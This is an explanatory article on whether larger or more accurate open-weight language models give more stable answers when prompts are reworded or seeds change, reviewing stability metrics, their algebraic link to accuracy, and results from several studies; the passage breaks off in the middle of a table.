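# Model size, accuracy and stability under changes of prompt and random seed in open-weight language models

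## What is varied, and what counts as stable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in response to a prompt, which is the written input a person or another program gives them. Their answers depend on the prompt's meaning, but also on details that should not matter, such as its exact wording or layout. Chance also affects the answers, because many systems choose each word partly at random. Stability is how little a model's answers or scores change when only these details or the random choices change; much of the literature calls it robustness. Larger models cost more to run, so anyone choosing among downloadable models will want to know whether the larger ones are also more stable.

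*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1 70B gave different answers to the same question, with the same ten options, when the instruction changed. The question was "Who was on the $500 bill?", from MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. When told to reply with only a single letter, the model chose William McKinley, which is right. When told to evaluate the question and select the most fitting response, it chose Benjamin Franklin. This example shows only that an answer can change. To find out how often this happens, and in which models, researchers need to define what they vary and what they count as stable.

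### Models and how they produce an answer

A model's parameters are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Model size is the number of parameters, so a "70B" model has 70 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights (nearly all of its parameters) the public can download. Open-source models also share their training data and code, while closed models offer only access over the internet (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Open weights make stability easier to study because the researcher controls the whole input. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) used only open-weight models, partly because commercial chatbots alter the user's prompt in undisclosed ways.

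A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name and generation, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. Members of a family usually share much of their design and training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing a small Llama with a large Mistral. Mixture-of-experts models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, use only some of their parameters to process each token, so their "size" can mean either the total parameter count or the much smaller active count.

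Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second, called instruction tuning, trains the base model further on instructions and suitable replies, and the resulting models have labels such as "instruct" or "chat". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that instruct models are less sensitive to the prompt than the base models they come from, so comparing a small base model with a large instruct model mixes the effect of size with that of instruction tuning.

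Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how even they are. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at temperature 2. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that sampling turns into greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.

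The random draws come from a number generator that starts from a seed. The same seed gives the same draws, and a different seed may lead to a different answer. In *The Token Not Taken* (2026), two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, write the same text when they sample with matching generators. They also write the same text under greedy decoding, which does not use the generator. Seed variation here means differences between runs of one finished model. Developers also use seeds during training, but changing a training seed produces a different model.

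Even greedy decoding does not always give the same output for the same prompt. Because computers round numbers, the order in which a graphics chip adds them can change the last digits of a sum, and so change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models greedily under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7B reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. A study that does not hold the hardware fixed may therefore attribute some changed answers to the prompt when rounding caused them.

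### Kinds of prompt variation

Habba and colleagues call two prompts intent-preserving if they were written to convey the same meaning. Their example is a question about who Mario's partner is, written with and without the words "Answer the following question". Prompts that meet this condition can differ in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

Formatting is the most superficial kind of prompt change. It covers the labels on the options (letters, Roman numerals), the character between them, spacing and line breaks. Even so, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

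Paraphrasing the instruction changes the text that tells the model what to do and leaves the question alone, as in the $500 bill example. This takes little work, since one new instruction serves a whole benchmark. Paraphrasing the questions takes more, because each needs its own rewording, which may ask something slightly different. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used one model to judge whether the two versions requested exactly the same information and another to check that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with these judgments in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from questions whose meaning changed, though probably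 not much.

Prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question. Researchers call these few-shot prompts, and call prompts without examples zero-shot. One can vary which examples appear, how many, and in what order. Changing the examples is a less pure test than the others, since an example can give the model useful information about the task. Habba and colleagues found that adding examples consistently made scores less sensitive to the rest of the prompt, but did not eliminate that sensitivity.

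In multiple-choice tests, researchers can also reorder the options. A stable model should still choose the same answer when its letter changes, so researchers have to compare the text of the chosen options, such as "Franklin", rather than their letters, such as D.

Habba and colleagues combined six kinds of option label, seven separators, six orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either no examples or five, which gave 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. Across these versions, the accuracy of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The range is so wide partly because they tried so many prompts. The best and worst of thousands of prompts will be further apart than the best and worst of ten.

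Most studies use far fewer variants, and the variants differ between studies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five: a light paraphrase, a reordered instruction, three solved examples, a different output format and a different framing of the task. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) used 24 configurations that mix paraphrases and examples with random strings and changes of temperature. The two papers therefore use "robustness" for different quantities.

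### Measures of stability

Suppose a model answers five questions, each with options A to D, under an original prompt and three rewordings. The table shows its answers, with the correct ones in bold.

| Question | Right answer | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | **A** | **A** | **A** | **A** |
| 2 | D | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | **C** | B | B | D |
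| 4 | B | A | **B** | **B** | **B** |
| 5 | D | C | A | A | B |
| Accuracy | | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The accuracy spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Here it is zero, although the answers to three of the five questions change. With the rewordings, the model no longer answers question 3 correctly but now answers question 4 correctly, so its accuracy stays the same. Reporting only the spread would therefore make the model look perfectly stable.

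The consistency rate counts agreement directly. Take all unordered pairs of answers to the same question, find the share that agree, and average over the questions. With N questions, n prompts, and aₖ agreeing pairs on question k, this is

consistency rate = (1/N) × Σₖ aₖ / [n(n − 1)/2].

Four prompts make six pairs per question. Questions 1 and 2 have six agreeing pairs each, question 4 has three, and questions 3 and 5 have one each, so 17 of the 30 pairs agree, or about 57%. This is the chance that the model gives the same answer to a randomly chosen question under two different prompts, also chosen at random. Nalbandyan and colleagues use this measure. Their printed formula counts each pair twice, which would double the result, but their explanation matches the calculation here.

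Strict consistency is the share of questions on which every variant gets the same answer. Questions 1 and 2 qualify, so it is 40%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use it as their main measure. It can never exceed the consistency rate, because the consistency rate also counts agreeing pairs of answers on questions where not all variants agree. Adding prompts can only lower strict consistency or leave it unchanged, so a figure from 24 configurations is hard to compare with one from ten.

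Neither measure takes into account whether the answers are right. Question 2 gets the same wrong answer four times and scores as fully consistent. Nalbandyan and colleagues argue that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats its mistakes may be preferable. That seems right for someone trying to predict or debug a system, but less so for a user who asks twice and takes agreement as a sign of truth. Strict accuracy avoids this problem by counting only questions answered correctly under every variant. In the table, only question 1 qualifies, so strict accuracy is 20%, half the accuracy measured with any single prompt.

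The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across rewordings. Comparing answers by letter, questions 3, 4 and 5 mismatch, so the rate is 60%. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues, who introduced the measure alongside strict accuracy, grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compare the grades instead of the answers. If the table recorded only right and wrong, question 5 would no longer count as a mismatch, because the model is wrong on it every time, and the rate would be 40%.

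The cancelling in the table also happens in real data. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% both on the original wording and when they took the majority answer across wordings, although its mismatch rate was 23.1%.

All of these measures except the mismatch rate also apply to seed variation if the columns stand for repeated runs of one prompt. Their names can mean different things in different papers. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) uses "sensitivity" for changes in a model's predictions across rephrasings, and "consistency" for how predictions vary among items of the same class. A model could do well on that measure of consistency and badly on the consistency rate defined above.

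### Size and accuracy as separate questions

Whether stability rises with size and whether it rises with accuracy are separate questions that can have different answers. They are easy to confuse because larger models tend to be more accurate, particularly within a family. There are exceptions, however. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3 4B got 90.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems right and Qwen3 8B only 81.1%. The 8B model should therefore have been steadier on these problems if stability rises with size, and the 4B model if it rises with accuracy. The mismatch rates were 7.3% for the 4B model and 8.4% for the 8B, a gap of fewer than two of the 152 problems, which is too small to support either answer.

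Researchers hold three main views. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a model becomes stable on a task as it masters that task, and that its size or design matters much less. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that size is a poor guide to stability, at least among models of 1B to 8B, and Nalbandyan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about models of up to 405B. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that the effect of size depends on how hard the task is. They measure error-incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a repeated mistake. In the Qwen3 family, they find that it falls with size on easy questions but stays level or rises on the hardest. These views are partly compatible, since accuracy could predict stability well even if the number of parameters did not. Researchers disagree more sharply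 about size alone. Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were more stable, a pattern that Karmakar and Chatterjee could hardly have detected with only one or two models from each family.

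## How far accuracy by itself determines stability

All three views rely on comparisons between more and less accurate models. Part of the difference in stability between them is a mathematical consequence of accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right can rarely change its answer. How large that part is depends on the models' accuracy and on how their errors are distributed across questions.

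### The agreement formula

Take one question, i, and let pᵢ be the chance that the model answers it correctly under a randomly chosen variant, which may be a new wording or a new seed. Now draw two variants independently. The model is right under both with probability pᵢ² and wrong under both with probability (1 − pᵢ)². The chance that the two results agree on correctness is the sum:

pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)² = 1 − 2pᵢ + 2pᵢ².

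The figure for a whole benchmark is the average of this over all questions. The average of pᵢ is the accuracy, m. The average of pᵢ² is m² + Var(pᵢ), because the variance of a set of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Substituting both gives

agreement = 1 − 2m + 2m² + 2Var(pᵢ) = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2Var(pᵢ).

The term 2m(1 − m) depends only on accuracy, while the variance depends on how much the model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question. The variance is zero if that chance is the same for every question, and largest if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. In the latter case every pᵢ is 0 or 1, so pᵢ² equals pᵢ, the variance is m − m² = m(1 − m), and agreement is 100%.

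Two models with 60% accuracy can therefore differ greatly in stability. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, agreement is 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 52%. If it always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong, agreement is 100%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast between AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. They consider the agent with fixed failures far more manageable, because its developers can find the tasks it fails and add safeguards for them.

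Higher accuracy leaves less room for such differences. The table gives the lowest possible agreement on correctness for two random variants and for 24, the number that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used. The highest possible agreement is 100% in every row.

| Accuracy | Lowest agreement, 2 variants | Lowest agreement, all of 24 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 0% |
| 60% | 52% | about 0% |
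| 80% | 68% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 82% | 8% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 29% |
| 99% | 98% | 79% |

The last column comes from the same reasoning. The chance that all n results are right or all are wrong is pᵢⁿ + (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and its average is lowest when every pᵢ equals m. At 95% accuracy, the guaranteed agreement is fairly high between two prompts but fairly low across 24.

These limits assume random, independent draws. Two particular prompts can agree less often. If each has 50% accuracy, they could succeed on opposite halves of the benchmark and never agree. If each has 95% accuracy, they must agree on at least 90% of the questions, since each fails on only 5%.

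The formula also needs a correction when there are few prompts, because it includes the chance of drawing the same prompt twice. In the five-question example above, the shares of correct answers are 1, 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so the accuracy is 0.4, the variance is 0.165 and the formula gives 85% agreement. The correction for n prompts multiplies the disagreement, here 15%, by n/(n − 1), here 4/3. Agreement is then 80%, which matches a direct count of 24 agreeing pairs out of 30.

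Several published results contain this decomposition in other forms. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's results into variance between questions and variance between answers to the same question. For right-or-wrong scores, the total variance is m(1 − m) and the variance between questions is Var(pᵢ). The variance between answers to the same question is half the disagreement rate, and it also determines how much a total score varies between seeds. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compare vision models with people and show that observed agreement exceeds the agreement expected from accuracy alone by twice a covariance. When a model is compared with itself, that covariance becomes Var(pᵢ). They also give the 90.5% agreement figure for two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time.

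Rabanser and colleagues measure "outcome consistency" as the average of (2pᵢ − 1)², which equals twice the agreement minus one. This measure depends partly on raw accuracy, although they present their reliability measures as independent of it. A model with 95% accuracy cannot score below 0.81, while a model with 60% accuracy can score as low as 0.04.

### Several wrong answers

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same. On other questions they can differ, and then agreement on correctness overstates agreement on the answer. Let qᵢₐ be the chance that the model gives answer a to question i. Two variants produce the same answer with probability

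Σₐ qᵢₐ²,

the sum of the squared answer probabilities. The right answer contributes pᵢ² to this sum. The wrong answers contribute (1 − pᵢ)² if the model always makes the same mistake. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, they contribute only (1 − pᵢ)²/(k − 1). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this even spread to estimate how often two different models would agree by chance.

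If a model has a 60% chance of answering each four-option question correctly, two runs will agree on 52% of questions when its wrong answers to a question are always the same option, and on 41% when they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the questions are open-ended and no wrong answer ever recurs, agreement drops to 36%, even though accuracy is still 60%.

Real models do switch between wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues report the chance that two randomly drawn wordings get different results, which is one minus the sum above. They calculate it both for whether the answer is correct and for the numerical answer itself. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3 8B averaged 26.6% accuracy across wordings. Two wordings disagreed on correctness 11% of the time but on the answer 45% of the time, so about three quarters of the changes were from one wrong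 answer to another.

Declining to answer has a similar effect. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B got only 0.9% and 1.1% right, but their mismatch rates were 2.6% and 21.8%. Llama declined to answer about 96% of the questions, while Qwen declined 62% and got most of the rest wrong. Since Qwen was almost never right, nearly all its changes must have been between declining and giving a wrong answer. If answers had been scored only as right or wrong, both models would have looked almost perfectly stable.

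### Stable success and stable failure

Agreement on correctness has two parts. Stable success, the average of pᵢ², is the chance of being right twice, and stable failure, the average of (1 − pᵢ)², is the chance of being wrong twice. Their sum is the agreement. Their difference is

stable success − stable failure = 2m − 1,

because pᵢ² − (1 − pᵢ)² = 2pᵢ − 1. Accuracy alone fixes this difference. At 60% accuracy it is always 20 percentage points: 36% against 16% if every question has the same chance, and 60% against 40% if the model never changes. It follows that when one of two equally accurate models is more stable, exactly half of its extra agreement consists of repeated failures.

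*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) separates stable correct verdicts from stable wrong ones for models that judge which of two replies is better. When the order of the replies was changed, the closed model GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in 80.9% of cases. It was right both times in 61.0% of cases and wrong both times in 19.9%. The open-weight Llama-3.3 70B was wrong both times in 11.7% of cases, and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1.6%.

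The least accurate model can rank as the most stable if it fails consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce results for 14 models on FinQA, a benchmark of questions about financial tables. Robustness here is one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on each question, so a question that the model always gets wrong counts as perfectly stable. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4%, and the highest robustness, 0.63. Qwen-2 7B, another open-weight model, also combined low accuracy with high stability.

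Some models are stable because their answers don't depend on the question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six four-option benchmarks, rewording the questions but keeping the options in order. Falcon 7B, EuroLLM 1.7B, BLOOM 560M and BLOOM 7.1B had identical accuracies to two decimal places on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%. The most likely explanation is that they nearly always chose the same option number, in which case rewording the questions would not have changed their answers. Athreya and Malladi observed this behaviour directly in several small open-weight models that read images.

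### What a correlation between accuracy and stability can show

A correlation between accuracy and stability is partly built in. To see how much, it helps to correct agreement for accuracy. The usual correction, known as Cohen's kappa, takes the agreement above the expected level and divides it by the most that could be above it. With 1 − 2m(1 − m) as the expected level, this becomes

corrected agreement = Var(pᵢ) / [m(1 − m)],

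which is 0 if every question has the same chance and 1 if the model never changes between right and wrong.

If every model in a study had a corrected agreement of 0.5, plain agreement would be 75% at 50% accuracy, 84% at 80% and 95% at 95%. Stability would appear to rise steadily with accuracy, even though all the models' errors were equally concentrated on particular questions. Below 50% accuracy, agreement would instead fall as accuracy rose, and at 20% accuracy it would again be 84%. The sign of the correlation between accuracy and stability can therefore depend on whether a benchmark is easy or hard for the models tested.

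Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to rule out this explanation by comparing measured robustness with a random baseline, which is the agreement expected across 24 configurations if a model's chance of success on each question equalled its overall accuracy. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 95 to 97%, the baseline was 33 to 54%, and measured robustness was 81 to 94%. But this baseline sets Var(pᵢ) to zero, so it is the lowest value possible at a given accuracy. Robustness will exceed it on any benchmark where some questions are harder than others. The gap shows that the models' errors are concentrated on certain questions, but not that accuracy brings more stability than the arithmetic requires.

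Their FinQA data give better evidence that robustness depends on more than its built-in link with accuracy. Robustness rises from 0.47 for a model with 28% accuracy to 0.59 for one with 47%, although that link alone would make it fall over this range.

The table applies the correction within a single model family, Qwen3, using figures from Faghih and colleagues. The models answered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without extended reasoning. "Maximum disagreement" is 2m(1 − m).

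| Model | Average accuracy | Maximum disagreement | Measured disagreement on correctness | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.3% | 49% | 23% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77.4% | 35% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.6% | 25% | 12% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.0% | 23% | 11% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.0% | 20% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.9% | 20% | 9% | 0.54 |

Disagreement falls by more than half between the smallest and largest models, while corrected agreement hardly changes. On this benchmark, the larger models are more stable in whether their answers are right or wrong, by about as much as expected from their accuracy.

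Two other results from the same data give more support to a link between size and stability. On MATH-500, corrected agreement is 0.69 to 0.74 for the three smaller models and 0.77 to 0.86 for the three larger ones, though these figures are based on only about 140 questions per model. If different wrong numbers on GSM8K count as disagreement, the 0.6B model's disagreement is 64% of the maximum that its accuracy allows, compared with 52% for the 32B model. The smaller model thus changes its wrong answers more than accuracy alone would explain.

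Users benefit from the gain in stability that comes with accuracy, whatever its cause, but a plain correlation cannot separate this gain from any further effect of skill or size. Even for a single model, accuracy does not determine stability. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) reports that prompts giving Llama 3 70B similar accuracy on a medical-records task had very different flip rates, which measure how often rewording a prompt changes the answer.

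To show more than the built-in link between accuracy and stability, a study has to report how many variants it used to measure stability and the average accuracy over those variants. It also has to report how often two variants are both right, both wrong with the same answer, both wrong with different answers, or split between right and wrong. Readers can then use these shares to correct for accuracy or to compare models that are equally accurate.

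*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this kind of correction is undefined at perfect accuracy, where it divides by zero. Just below perfect accuracy, the result depends on only a handful of errors. Corrected agreement also depends on the benchmark, because a mixture of very easy and very hard questions raises Var(pᵢ) for almost any model, so figures are comparable only when they come from the same questions. A model that always chooses the first option gets a corrected agreement of 1 as long as the options stay in the same order.

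## The view that stability follows competence

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that wording stops mattering once a model has mastered a task. They start from earlier findings that neural networks with different designs learn examples in a similar order, which suggests that some tasks are easier than others for almost any model. They reason that an easy task should stay easy however someone presents it. A model that has learned to judge thousands of different film reviews already handles very varied input, so a reworded instruction should make little difference.

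On this view, a model's stability on a task mostly reflects how well it knows that task, and only slightly a general trait of the model. The same model could be stable on film reviews and unstable on graduate-level physics. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could spend less effort on measuring and improving robustness separately, since it should improve as scores do. They also conclude that models may already be reliable enough for real use on older tasks, where they score close to 100%.

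### Nine models on six datasets

The experiment covered nine open-weight models: two gpt-oss models, three Llamas and one each from Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi series. The smallest, phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to models with only a few billion. Each model answered 100 questions from each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, lowest to highest model | Average |
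|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? | 95–97% | 97% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 88–94% | 92% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice in many subjects | 70–84% | 76% |
| RewardBench | Which reply is better? | 67–78% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple choice, up to ten options | 50–80% | 61% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 34–68% | 45% |

The 24 configurations combine two wordings of the prompt, two or four solved examples, three levels of noise and two temperatures (0.2 and 0.6). The prompt either had no noise, had every space replaced by another character such as a tab, or had 70 random characters added at the beginning and end. The researchers told the models to give only the final answer, and ignored differences in capitalization and spacing when comparing answers. Both temperatures are above zero, so some of the changed answers come from random sampling,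 and the experiment mixes prompt variation with seed variation.

Nine models and six datasets give 54 pairs of accuracy and strict consistency. A straight line fitted to these pairs has a slope of 1.05, so strict consistency rises by about one percentage point for each percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy accounts for 92.4% of the variance in strict consistency.

Strict consistency on IMDB was 81 to 94%, which is high for a test that includes strings of random characters. But at 81%, a model with at least 95% accuracy still changed its answer at least once on 19 of 100 film reviews. This casts some doubt on the suggestion that near-perfect accuracy makes a model ready for sensitive work.

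### What the regression can show

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare these results with their random baseline, which is essentially accuracy raised to the 24th power, or 48% at 97% accuracy. But that baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that a model is certain to get 94% of the reviews right and answers the other 6% by tossing a coin. Its accuracy is still 94% + 3% = 97%. It will almost never give the same answer all 24 times on a coin-toss review, so its strict consistency is about 94%. This equals the best figure on IMDB, and the only assumption about mastery is that most film reviews are easy and a few are ambiguous.

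Pooling the datasets creates another difficulty, because most of the differences in accuracy are between datasets. Accuracy is high for every model on IMDB and low for nearly every model on GPQA. A calculation from the published accuracies puts about 87% of the variance between the averages of the six datasets and 13% between models on the same dataset. If all nine models had identical strict consistency on each dataset, and it rose linearly with the dataset's average accuracy, accuracy would still account for 87% of the variance in strict consistency, not much less than the reported 92.4%. But it would be useless for predicting which model was steadier on any dataset.

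Besides difficulty, the datasets differ in the number of wrong answers per question. IMDB and BoolQ have one, while MMLU-Pro has up to nine, which gives a model more ways to be inconsistent.

How serious this is depends on what the regression is for. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mainly make a claim about tasks, and the differences between datasets are proper evidence for it, because models do answer more consistently on datasets that are easy for them. But someone choosing between two models for one task needs to know whether the more accurate model is also more stable, and the pooled regression line is little help with that.

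Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in accuracy among its possible causes, to check whether particular settings were responsible for the results. About 70% of the tests for wording, noise, number of examples and temperature showed no significant effect, and the largest effect accounted for about 0.5% of the variation. This shows that no setting was much better or worse on average, but individual answers could still have changed between settings.

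Faghih and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of stability" for accuracy that stays fairly steady while individual answers change. They compare strict accuracy with the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording, and interpret the gap as knowledge the model has but cannot use reliably. Some of the gap must be luck, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right given enough attempts. To the extent that the rest is real knowledge, knowing an answer is not enough for stability, and the competence view needs a stricter definition of mastery.

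### Evidence from questions about tables

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues find further support in ToRR, a benchmark that several of them had published a year earlier. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, eight of them open-weight, on ten datasets of questions and writing tasks about tables. They presented each table in 35 ways, with five versions of the table in each of seven text formats, including HTML, JSON and comma-separated values. One version was the original, and each of the other four had one alteration: swapped rows, swapped columns, rows turned into columns, or added empty rows. All models used greedy decoding.

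The table gives the open-weight models' averages over all ten datasets. Robustness is again based on the gap between a model's best and worst score on each question.

| Model | Total parameters (active, if fewer) | Average task score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 72B | 72B | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.44 | 0.59 |
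| Mixtral 8x22B | 141B (39B) | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B (13B) | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Models with higher task scores are usually more robust. The correlation is about 0.91 across all 14 models and 0.88 across these eight. These correlations are better evidence for choosing between models than the pooled regression, because every model was tested on the same datasets. There are exceptions. Mixtral 8x7B has a higher task score than Mistral 7B but is less robust, and Qwen2 72B is more robust than Llama 3.1 405B although their task scores are almost identical.

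Results for single datasets are less uniform. On WikiTableQuestions, which asks about tables from Wikipedia, the correlation between task score and robustness is 0.98, but it falls to 0.73 without three Mistral models that did badly on both. On FinQA, a dataset of financial questions, the correlation is −0.11, but it rises to 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest robustness, 0.63, and an accuracy of 4%.

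FinQA marks each answer right or wrong, so a robustness of 0.63 means the result was the same in all 35 versions for 63% of the questions. A model with 4% accuracy can have been right every time on at most about 4% of the questions. It must therefore have been wrong every time on at least about 59%, which is the opposite of the stability that the competence view describes.

In the original ToRR paper, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues stress how brittle all the models are, since even the best robustness score, from a closed Claude model, is only 0.70. The later paper treats the same data as a sign that robustness grows with ability. Both readings fit the data, because no model came close to mastering the tasks (the best average task score was 0.50).

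### Exceptions among the nine models

The clearest exception in the newer experiment is the pair gpt-oss-120b (117B total parameters, 5.1B active) and gpt-oss-20b (21B total, 3.6B active), which belong to the same family. On BoolQ, their accuracies were about one point apart, but the larger model had a strict consistency of 78% and the smaller 56%. On MMLU, they differed by 6 points in accuracy and 40 points in consistency. The regression line would predict consistency differences of about 1 point on BoolQ and 6 points on MMLU. The random baseline is steeper near the top of the scale, but even there one point of accuracy corresponds to only about six points of consistency.

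A comparison with Llama 4 Scout (109B total parameters, 17B active) fits this view even less well. On BoolQ, Scout was much more stable than gpt-oss-20b, although its accuracy was six points lower, at 88%. Its strict consistency was 70.4 points above its random baseline, which puts it at about 75%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that models can differ in inherent robustness, and they point out the gpt-oss case, but they argue that such effects are modest compared with the overall trend. They also note that on any one dataset, the amount of variation per question has a similar distribution for all the models. This is a fair defence of the claim about tasks, but it is less helpful to a user, because most of the trend's strength comes from differences between datasets, and a 22-point difference in consistency on a single dataset is large in practice.

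Strict consistency may also exaggerate the gap. A question counts as unstable if even one of 24 answers deviates, so gpt-oss-20b could have failed on 44 questions while losing less than two points of accuracy. Some deviations might be formatting errors, such as an extra word that makes a correct answer fail an exact comparison. Hua, Tang and colleagues ask in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature has causes of this kind.

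Ashury-Tahan and colleagues answer the objection that everything depends on one measure by reporting that other measures give similar trends. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores on each question and the relative drop in score when the prompt changes. The printed formula for the drop divides by the score on the altered prompt, so it is undefined when the model gets that version wrong. They also separated questions that a model always gets right from those it always gets wrong, and found almost the same pattern when they counted only the first group.

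That separation solves the FinQA problem, because repeated failure no longer improves a model's score. But the measures still depend on accuracy. The share of questions that a model always gets right can never exceed its accuracy, so the two would tend to rise together in any case. Likewise, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores on a question is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of correct answers, and this shrinks as p approaches 1. Agreement between these measures is therefore weak evidence that mastery itself brings stability.

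### Changes inside the model

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Ruiyang Qin and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai measure how a new prompt format changes a model's internal use of a question. They compare models by size, training and design rather than accuracy, and did not set out to test the competence view. Their results are still relevant to it because the factors they find to reduce sensitivity usually also make models more capable.

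The method breaks the model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words. The score, v, is the log-odds of the correct answer, log[p/(1 − p)]. The researchers hide words in the question and options, run the model again and record how v changes. For the words "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand", where the pair means a beginner, the joint contribution is

I(green, hand) = v(both visible) − v(only "green" visible) − v(only "hand" visible) + v(neither visible).

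This is the part of the score that appears only when both words are present. The same alternating sum defines a contribution for any larger set of words, and the contributions add up exactly to the original score. Qin and colleagues also allow for contributions that appear when any one word in a set is present. They divide the contributions by the largest one and keep those above 0.1. For n words, the model has to process 2ⁿ masked versions, so the method is practical only for short questions or selected words in longer ones.

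They then compare each contribution under two prompt formats. If it is a under one format and b under the other, the change is

|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|)/2].

This is zero when nothing changes and has a maximum of 2, reached when the contribution falls to zero or changes sign. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.62 to 0.61, a change of about 0.03 on this scale. The joint contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, a change of 2, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The sensitivity score is the average of these changes over contributions, questions and pairs of formats.

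Qin and colleagues applied this to 50 open-weight models, using five formats that differed in capital letters, colons and option labels. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral 7B. Sensitivity fell with size in most model series.

| Instruction-tuned series | Smallest model | Sensitivity | Largest model | Sensitivity |
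|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B | 1.69 | 70B | 1.43 |
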